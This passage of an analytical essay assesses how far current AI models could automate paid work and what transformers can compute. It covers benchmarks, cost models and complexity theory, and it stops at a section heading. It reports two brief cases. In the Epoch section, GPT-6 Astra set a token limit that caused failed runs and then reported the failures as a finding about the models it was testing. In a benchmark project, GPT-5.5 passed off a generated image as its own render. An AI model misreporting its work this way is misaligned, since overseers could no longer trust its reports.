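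Protein researchers had far fewer examples, but they could score predictions exactly against structures determined in the laboratory, and a wrong prediction usually leads to nothing worse than a failed experiment. AlphaFold 2's specialised parts seem to have made up for some of the missing data. Once AlphaFold 2 had supplied millions of predicted structures to train on, a plain transformer could come fairly close to matching it. Specialised designs may therefore be most valuable while data is scarce.

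Robotics is worse off on all three counts. No collection of recorded movements compares to the text on the internet, so people mostly have to create the data by steering robots by hand. A thousand robots working eight hours a day for a year, at 50 commands per second, would record about 530 billion commands. That is less than a five-hundredth of the 300 trillion tokens of public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate exist. Neighbouring commands are also nearly identical. Scoring is laborious too. XDOF runs six workstations in parallel, and people label the failed grasps and collisions.

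Mistakes also have more serious consequences. A robot that drops a plate breaks it, and one that nudges a cup must then deal with the cup in its new position. Even a correct movement can come too late. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds before moving and is far too large to run on board a robot. Dedicated models such as π0.7 are small and fast enough, but they lack the broad knowledge of the largest language models. Combining the two may require changes to the architecture, even if the main problem is a lack of data.

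## How much existing models could change work if progress stopped

Robots still fail at most household jobs, but much paid work happens entirely on a computer, where language models already operate. How much of that work would change without further progress depends on what a model can do under good conditions, what products let it do, and what organisations use it for. People often confuse these three.

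Existing models score high on tests of professional work under good conditions. The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that on 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's 83% of the time. The data company Mercor tests agents on multi-hour assignments in banking, law and consulting, and its *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5%.

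A product can offer less than the model behind it. Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sends suspected hacking requests to a weaker model. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the filter also caught harmless coding and debugging requests, and the product's score on a software-engineering test fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Scores on office tasks hardly changed.

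Organisations' use of AI lags further behind. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Stanford panel that reviews the field every five years found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. If progress stopped, the first quantity would stay roughly the same, but the other two could keep rising for years.

### The five-year claim

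In a May 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued that existing methods were already enough to automate office work. Assuming normal progress, Douglas predicted a "drop-in white collar worker", which he called very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five. Bricken said automation should still follow within five years if progress "totally stalls", even if developers had to feed the model every task by hand, because data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and so easy to collect. Douglas agreed that current algorithms would suffice, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data".

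The claim therefore allows developers to keep collecting data and training new models beyond those on sale in May 2025, and assumes only that algorithms stop improving. When Patel asked what sort of data he had in mind, Douglas imagined pre-training on "every screen in America", followed by reinforcement learning on long tasks with outcomes that are easy to judge, such as whether a website works and people like it.

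Their economic argument compares the cost of this data with the salaries it could replace. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) counts about 1.7 million software engineers in the United States, with a median salary of $133,000, or some $226 billion a year in total. A billion dollars spent on training environments for that one occupation would be less than half a percent of its annual pay. The argument is weaker for smaller occupations. American writing jobs together pay about $25 billion, by the same source's figures, and good writing is also harder to score than working code.

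In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), Patel replied that he thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if progress stopped. He thought more data would not change this figure much, because models cannot learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and still paid people to do them.

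Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered that some fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. On that view, Patel's problems came more from the available products than from the models. But Greenblatt also doubted that massive white-collar automation would happen without further progress.

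The two forecasts are also about different things. Bricken was talking about tasks, while Patel was talking about employment and set no deadline. Suppose AI saves a share s of the hours an occupation needs, and demand for its output grows by a share g. Employment then changes by a factor of

(1 − s)(1 + g)

If AI saves 40% of the hours and demand grows by 25%, employment falls by 25%. If demand stays the same, saving 25% of the hours causes the same loss. Patel could therefore be right even if AI took over far more than a quarter of office tasks.

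### Why nobody can test the claim cleanly

Progress has not stopped, so neither forecast can be tested under the conditions it assumed. If AI does most office work by 2030, better algorithms will have helped, so the result won't show whether Patel's estimate for stalled progress was right. If it doesn't, Douglas and Bricken can argue that companies never collected enough of the right data.

Newer models are trained on some of what the two researchers asked for, since laboratories now buy many simulated offices and expert-written tasks. But their training also uses more compute and better algorithms, and the companies don't publish enough to separate the effects. A closer test would be to train a model on 2026 job data with a 2025 recipe, much as Patel and Han combined old recipes with new datasets for pre-training.

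### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on what models can do with whole pieces of paid work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They removed those that a standard test can't handle, such as local photography, back-end programming and search-engine optimisation (whose results take time to appear). They also removed work that involves dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management.

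They then recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for $41 on average. Each sample came with the brief, the input files and the finished product. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, Mazeika and colleagues had 240 projects in 23 categories, including product design, architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

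An agent gets the brief and the input files. Three people then compare its result with the professional's and judge whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, equivalent to six of the 240 projects. The work it completed was worth $1,720, out of about $144,000 for the whole set. Across all the agents, 46% of results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

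Scores have risen quickly since then. The figures for mid-2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and those for November from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
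| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In April 2026, Tawil could still cite the March score as evidence that change would be slow, but the score rose tenfold in the following eight months.

The index leaves out conversations with clients and colleagues, which take up much of many jobs, so an automation rate of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs. Models usually do worse on coding tasks that take humans longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the index's projects. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but in mid-2026 they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

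### Better tools or better models

The test conditions changed along with the models. For the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety ran Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI models in Codex, with a full desktop and more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. Each project could run for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out.

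Nobody has published a run of the 2025 models under these conditions, so the improvement from 2.5% to 8.3% could come from either source. The original study has only limited evidence of how much the harness mattered. GPT-5 scored 1.7% using a command line and 0.8% using a graphical desktop, a difference of about two projects.

Comparisons between models in the same round are more useful. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of harness, but its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Opus 5.5. If Anthropic gave both models similar tools, the choice of model accounts for about half of the 39-point rise since October 2025. Better tools probably mattered most early on, when many agents could not produce a usable file. Professional software also helps a model more if the model can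 operate it, so the effects of better tools and better models can't simply be added together.

The gain is less visible elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singles out Fable 5.2's Remote Labor Index score as a large and important improvement over Opus 5.5, but says Opus 5.5 still leads on two tests in which a judge rates finished office work. He finds Fable 5.2 no better for most everyday purposes.

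### One organisation's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI agents on three tasks that Epoch's staff do: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing a newsletter article and publishing a finished one. The agents failed at all of them. Claude's article improved after about forty comments from Ho, but he would still have preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

The organisation then built a larger test, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards that apply to employees' work. That still counts as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models under test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not reach the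 employee standard either, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Models did become good enough at one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues expect that AI will likewise have little economic effect on other tasks until its work is good enough, and that people will then quickly hand those tasks over.

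### Productivity, use and jobs

The best controlled evidence comes from programming. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI was now speeding developers up. Developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This reluctance has also made such experiments harder to run. Both results concern older models than today's.

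Tawil describes a randomised trial outside programming, at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing product ideas. He also cites engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic who say they have automated nearly all their coding. These engineers know the tools unusually well, so their experience is probably better evidence of what is possible than of typical use.

Surveys of adoption can be misleading if they count users instead of hours. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so their use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since, but it still matters whether a survey counts users or hours.

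Effects on jobs are harder to establish. A Stanford study from November 2025, which Tawil cites, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Employment had not changed for older workers or in less exposed occupations. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the fall. Even if it did, a fall among the youngest workers is much smaller than the loss of a quarter of all white-collar employment.

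### Causes of delay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy, and argue that the last step is limited by how fast people and institutions adapt.

Reliability is the first obstacle. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, a company that can't tell where the mistakes are has to check everything. Narayanan and Kapoor found that nearly two years of rapid gains in ability, up to the end of 2025, had brought only modest gains in consistency and predictability. They compare AI agents with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to become dependable. One reply is that most office mistakes do less harm than a car crash, and that companies already review the work of fallible employees. But the review has to be thorough.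 In one architecture project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted a picture from an image generator in place of a render of its own crude 3D model, and somebody had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human judges' figure.

Models also have to work with existing software and records. Ho needs about two hours to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. In February 2026, Claude's browser extension struggled to copy the text, and OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Newer models are better at operating software, so this obstacle is shrinking. They still don't have access to what two colleagues agreed over lunch, and a company may have good reasons to keep an agent out of its payroll system.

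Liability depends less on what the model can do. During Ho's test, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. In medicine, law and finance, such an error has worse consequences, and regulations often require a licensed person to take responsibility. Those who expect rapid change reply that this requirement protects the person who signs more than the juniors who prepare the work. Some top lawyers bill over $1,000 an hour, which gives firms a strong reason to automate that preparation.

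Reorganising work around AI may take longest. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor gained factories little, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the factory floor. Similarly, automating one step of office work moves the bottleneck to another. Ho gives the example that if Claude wrote better podcast interview questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation. The main counterargument is that new competitors can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older companies that don't change.

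If progress stopped, reliability and ease of integration would improve more slowly, which strengthens the case that change would be gradual. But managers could redesign their work around a stable tool without worrying that next year's model would make the redesign obsolete.

### When automating a task pays

Suppose a company lets a model attempt each project, pays someone to check the result, and has a professional redo the failures from scratch. Let m be the model's cost per project, e its error rate, t the hours of checking, h the hours a professional needs for the project, and w the hourly wage. The expected cost per project is

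m + wt + ewh

Automation saves money if this is less than wh, the cost of using the professional from the start.

The average project on the Remote Labor Index takes a professional h = 28.9 hours at w = $21.90 an hour, for a cost of $633. The table assumes that the model uses the full $150 budget that Fable 5 had. The first three rows use success rates from the index, and the last uses a hypothetical rate.

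| Success rate | Checking time | Model | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | 2 hours | $150 | $44 | $533 | $727 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | 2 hours | $150 | $44 | $372 | $566 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | 5 hours | $150 | $110 | $372 | $632 |
| 90% | 2 hours | $150 | $44 | $63 | $257 |

The company loses money at Fable 5's success rate and saves 11% at Fable 5.2's. Three more hours of checking would eliminate that saving, as would a 1% chance of an undetected $10,000 mistake, which adds $100 to the expected cost. The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, and that a failed attempt is worthless, though in practice a flawed draft often saves some time.

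Wages change the result considerably. If the same project required a specialist at $219 an hour, the professional would cost $6,326 and the automated route about $4,300, a saving of 32%. But a $150 attempt isn't worth making on a task that a person finishes for $20. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) observes that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

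If models stopped improving but chips kept getting cheaper at the recent pace of 1.49-fold per year, the $150 attempt would cost about $20 after five years. The total in the second row would fall from $566 to $436, including $372 for redoing failures. Cheaper chips alone can't reduce that $372. Reducing it would take better tools or a higher success rate from job-specific training, the route Douglas and Bricken had in mind.

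## What transformers cannot compute, and how far extra steps and tools help

Training on job data helps only with work that the model can do in principle. Dubach argues that some work is beyond the transformer because it "has a ceiling, and the ceiling is proved". Most of the proofs he cites establish less than he suggests, and some have little to do with transformers.

### A fixed number of layers

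GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each token it writes takes one pass through them, however hard the question is. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so an answer that depends on a long series of inferences, each building on the one before, may need more layers than the model has.

Reusing layers increases the number of layers a transformer applies in sequence to each token, but that number is still fixed. GLM-5.4, for example, runs some of its layers twice and always applies 106 in sequence to every token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model gets more depth only by writing a token and reading it back in, which starts another pass.

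### The class TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on zeros and ones. TC⁰ (pronounced "T C zero") is the class of problems that circuits can solve under three restrictions:

- The depth, meaning the longest path from input to output, is the same however long the input is.
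- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs.

Majority gates can count, so TC⁰ includes adding up long lists of numbers, multiplying and sorting. It also includes every operation in a transformer layer, because a shallow circuit can multiply the vectors, add up the results and take the averages that attention needs. Stacking a fixed number of shallow circuits produces another shallow circuit, so a single pass through a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

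The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, which gives about 20 bits for a million tokens. This is realistic, since actual models use 16 or 32 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs and does not cover a model that reads its own output.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and somebody swaps two of them at a time.

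| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 4 | D E C B A |
| 3 and 5 | D E A B C |

A machine that reads one swap at a time only has to store which of 120 possible orders the cups are in. A transformer that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. Language contains similar problems. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) gives the example "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each relation leads from one person to another.

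With two cups, counting the swaps is enough, because an odd number leaves the cups exchanged. With three or four, the order of the swaps matters, but the problem still reduces to a fixed number of counting problems. That method fails with five cups. As *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) recounts, David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If NC¹ is strictly larger than TC⁰, as most specialists believe, no transformer can track five cups through swap lists of every length in a single pass.

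But a logarithm grows slowly. A network can replace each pair of neighbouring swaps with their combined effect, then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. If each round used four layers, a 96-layer network could fit 24 rounds, enough for 16.8 million swaps. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a large model from tracking any list it is likely to be given.

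The limit does show up in small networks. He and colleagues found that without written steps, accuracy collapsed once the list became too long for the network's depth, and that deeper networks stayed accurate on longer lists. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) found that Mamba also needs more layers for longer lists. Unlike older recurrent networks, Mamba has a running state simple enough to compute for many tokens in parallel, so it has the same limit. Adding Mamba layers to a transformer therefore doesn't remove the limit.

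Other tasks are much harder in a single pass. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeating this a thousand times. Unless the divisor's prime factors are known, nobody has a way to avoid doing the squarings one after another, and 96 layers would probably be too few.

### Proofs that depend on conjectures

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that even the much larger gap between TC⁰ and P is unproved. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Hardly anyone expects TC⁰ to equal P, because then almost all useful computation could happen at a fixed depth.

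However, one expectation of this kind has recently proved wrong, and a theorem that Dubach cites depended on it. The theorem shows that the computation needed for exact attention must grow with the square of the text's length, unless the strong exponential-time hypothesis is false. That hypothesis concerns how long it takes to find values that make a logical formula true. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm that refutes it, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The proof therefore no longer rules out a faster way to compute exact attention, though the refutation does not provide one.

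### What written steps add

The cup problem becomes easy if the model writes out the table above. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a transformer with one or two layers can work it out. He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write out these steps for lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements, and the transformers solved every length. When the researchers erased the written steps before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance (one in 60 in this version).

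In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a model gains from writing more steps. The table gives their results, along with those that Kolaitis and Sengupta collected, for an input of n tokens.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (20 for a million tokens) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
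| In proportion to n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can |

The proof for P has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records the symbol the machine wrote in one step and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the moves to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote there. Attention can do all of this with some small changes to the standard layer.

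This result shows what is possible, but the computation can be very expensive. An algorithm that takes n² steps needs a million tokens for an input of 1,000 and 100 million for an input of 10,000. At $15 per million tokens, the first costs $15 and the second $1,500. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical for a large model.

He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. Part of the drop may come from deleting the answer, since the reasoning usually states it somewhere and a model can still find it among shuffled sentences. The result therefore doesn't show that the problems are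 too deep for a single pass. Models have also become better at solving problems without written reasoning as their pre-training loss has fallen, so the amount of writing a given problem needs isn't fixed.

### Memory and code

Written steps have to fit in the model's context unless a harness stores them in external memory. Each read or write to that memory uses extra tokens, and the model makes mistakes when it retrieves the wrong entry or an outdated one.

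Code execution doesn't let a transformer solve any new class of problems, since written steps already cover everything a computer can do, but it makes the steps far cheaper. If each order of the cups takes five tokens to write, tracking a million swaps takes 5 million tokens and costs $75 at the price above. Over that many steps, even a tiny error rate would almost certainly make the result wrong. A program of a few lines can track all the swaps in about a second.

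The model still has to write a correct program and give it the right input. If the swaps are scattered through a novel, the model has to recognise that "Ann and Bob traded seats" is one of them. Transformers are well suited to this because they can interpret many sentences in parallel.

Some problems remain hard even with unlimited tools. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP question. Other problems have no general solution, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Any successor to the transformer that runs on a computer will face the same limits.

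### What training finds

A theorem that a transformer can solve a problem proves only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may never find them. Multiplication is an example. Dubach supports his claim of a proven ceiling by citing GPT-4, which got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. But multiplication is in TC⁰ even for very long numbers, so no theorem about depth explains the errors, which instead show that training had not produced a reliable method.

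*The Illusion of State* reports that transformers and Mamba also needed extra layers for a tracking task that TC⁰ circuits can solve. Either these networks can solve only some of the problems in TC⁰, or a shallow solution exists but is hard to learn.

GPT-4 also did worse as problems required more steps that built on one another, according to work that Merrill and Sabharwal cite. Small independent errors at each step would produce an exponential decline in accuracy. Part of the explanation may also be that the model matches patterns and cannot combine what it knows, as critics often conclude from such declines.

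A more specific difficulty is length generalisation, which means learning a procedure from short examples and then applying it correctly to longer ones. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves, for an idealised model of training, that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and the usual position encodings is guaranteed to extend a written procedure to longer inputs only if the problem is in TC⁰. A model trained on short examples may therefore fail to learn much of what written steps add in theory.

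To imitate a Turing machine, the model has to find the most recent entry for a given position, and a habit learned on short records often fails on long ones. Kraus and colleagues suggest two changes. The first is to give every position its own label, which means the vocabulary must grow with the problem. The second is to have the model record changes instead of values. For example, if a lamp was off at first and the record shows it being turned on three times and off twice, the model can work out by counting that the lamp is now on, without finding the last entry.

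With both changes, Kraus and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine and extend the procedure to longer inputs. In their experiments, the changes also improved small transformers trained from scratch and helped existing models of 7 to 70 billion weights when used in prompts. The changes alter only how the data is written out, so the layers stay the same. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can lead a transformer to reason step by step, but only with the right training data.

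### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ran the best-known experiment on this subject. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on puzzles that the researchers made larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people who have to cross a river. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on large ones, and the paper concluded that reasoning had only delayed this failure.

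A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected to how the test scored answers. (Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, so 15 disks require 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the list would be about 330,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because under the usual rules six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

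Both objections are right, and a third is that small errors compound over many moves. A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would solve the disk puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. On a chart this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. But these objections don't explain the failures on the checker puzzle, which always has a solution and takes only (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 for ten checkers of each colour. Those failures show that the models of 2025 really were unreliable at following a plan.

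Newer models have done much better on comparable work. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also require planning, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly once it could keep its earlier reasoning. The November 2026 AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Levent Alpöge's version is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Computational Complexity. At that length, even very rare errors would ruin a proof if no checker caught them.

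### Whether false statements are unavoidable

Dubach also says that language models must hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, and that neither better data nor further training can fix this. The main theorem comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur, so about 20% of the statements to which it gives a 20% probability should be true.

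The argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthdays mentioned in the training text appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the birthdays in new text from the same source will be new to the model. A calibrated model has to give unseen birthdays about that much probability. But it has no basis for separating the correct ones from the incorrect ones, so nearly all the unseen birthdays it produces will be wrong.

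*Innovation* (2026) explains that the proof assumes a model that generates statements without a prompt, and counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a true sentence that is absent from Wikipedia. A model that answers questions can look things up or decline to answer, and the theorem rules out neither. Dubach's other theorem is that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly. This is true of all computer programs, and a program can avoid saying anything false by admitting when it doesn't know.

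*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that respond to prompts. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. They show that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Their analysis does not depend on the transformer or on next-word prediction, so a new architecture with the same objectives would have the same problem.

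"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why models go on guessing after further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of its answer therefore expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from declining. If a wrong answer loses a point, the expected score for guessing falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so declining is better. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. Developers can change this scoring without changing the network, but a more cautious model will also decline some questions it would have got right.

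### What a new architecture could change

Of all these limits, only the fixed number of sequential layers is a matter of architecture in the strict sense.

| Limit | What it applies to | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers in sequence | A single pass | Written steps or code |
| Size of the context | A model without external storage | External memory |
| Problems with no fast or no general solution | Every computer | None known; approximate answers sometimes suffice |
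| Failure on longer inputs | What training finds | Better formats, longer examples or code |
| Confident guessing | Training objectives and scoring | Search, and credit for admitting ignorance |

A network that processed tokens strictly one after another could track the cups without writing anything down, but it would lose the parallel training that made very large models practical. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and suspect that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Writing out steps avoids most of that loss, because the model still processes existing text in parallel during training and works one step at a time only when solving a problem.

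## Learning from few examples and learning after deployment

A model that can write out steps and run code can compute almost anything in principle, but it still has to learn from training which steps to take. Critics see two weaknesses in how today's models learn. The models have low sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data than a person to reach the same level of skill. They also lack continual learning, because their weights stop changing once a developer releases them. The weaknesses are related, because a model learning on the job would have to learn from the small amount of data in one worker's experience, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

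### Patel's estimate

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, close to his figure of 200 million tokens. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a million-fold. The gap would be 50,000-fold at 10 trillion tokens and would reach a million-fold only at 200 trillion.

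The result depends heavily on what counts as data.

| What counts | Person by age 18 | Model | Model's data relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, smaller training set | 200 million tokens | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 times |
| Language, larger training set | 200 million tokens | 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 times |
| Language and the senses | 100 billion tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 100–1,000 times |
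| Raw bits, from one eye alone | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits (100 trillion tokens) | 0.4 times |

The third row uses Patel's estimate that sensory information brings a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The last row uses the estimate in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, a person receives more data than a model does, but raw bits are a poor measure because most of what the eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before.

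Patel doubts that the senses explain much, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This shows that neither sight nor hearing is essential. But a blind child still hears, touches things and moves around, so it doesn't follow that a child could learn as fast from text alone.

Evolution is another possible source of hidden training. Patel replies that the genome is only 3 gigabytes, too small to hold a trained network when leading models take up terabytes. (Its 3 billion letters carry two bits each, so it is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, while each brain still has to learn its connections within a lifetime. He also argues that evolution can't explain why people need so much less help than models to learn later skills. An educated person doesn't need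 a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, but by his account a trained model still needs hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill.

The least reliable part of the comparison is deciding what counts as the same skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Counting the sixteen years of growing up as preparation raises that to about 93,000 waking hours and changes the ratio by a factor of 4,700. Patel says the data behind self-driving cars is still 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. A language model's training text also covers dozens of languages, law, medicine and much else that no single person learns. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found that people were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at predicting the next token, which is the task language models train on.

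### Whether bigger models would close the gap

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so some people expect models to need as little data as humans once they are big enough. Patel responds with a checkable argument based on the scaling law from Hoffmann's group.

At the best split of compute, the law's penalty for size is β/α times its penalty for data. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it can reach the same loss with a data penalty as large as the old total. The factor by which its data can shrink is

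(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the replication's, a little below Patel's factor of 10. For a model trained on ten times the usual ratio of text to weights, it is about 30, still far below a thousand.

If the formula holds this far outside its tested range, larger models alone will not be enough. But the formula describes one way of training, in which the model sees each text once. Repeated passes, better training text and better objectives could all change the formula's constants without new types of layer, and Patel's calculation doesn't cover them.

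### Sutskever on generalisation

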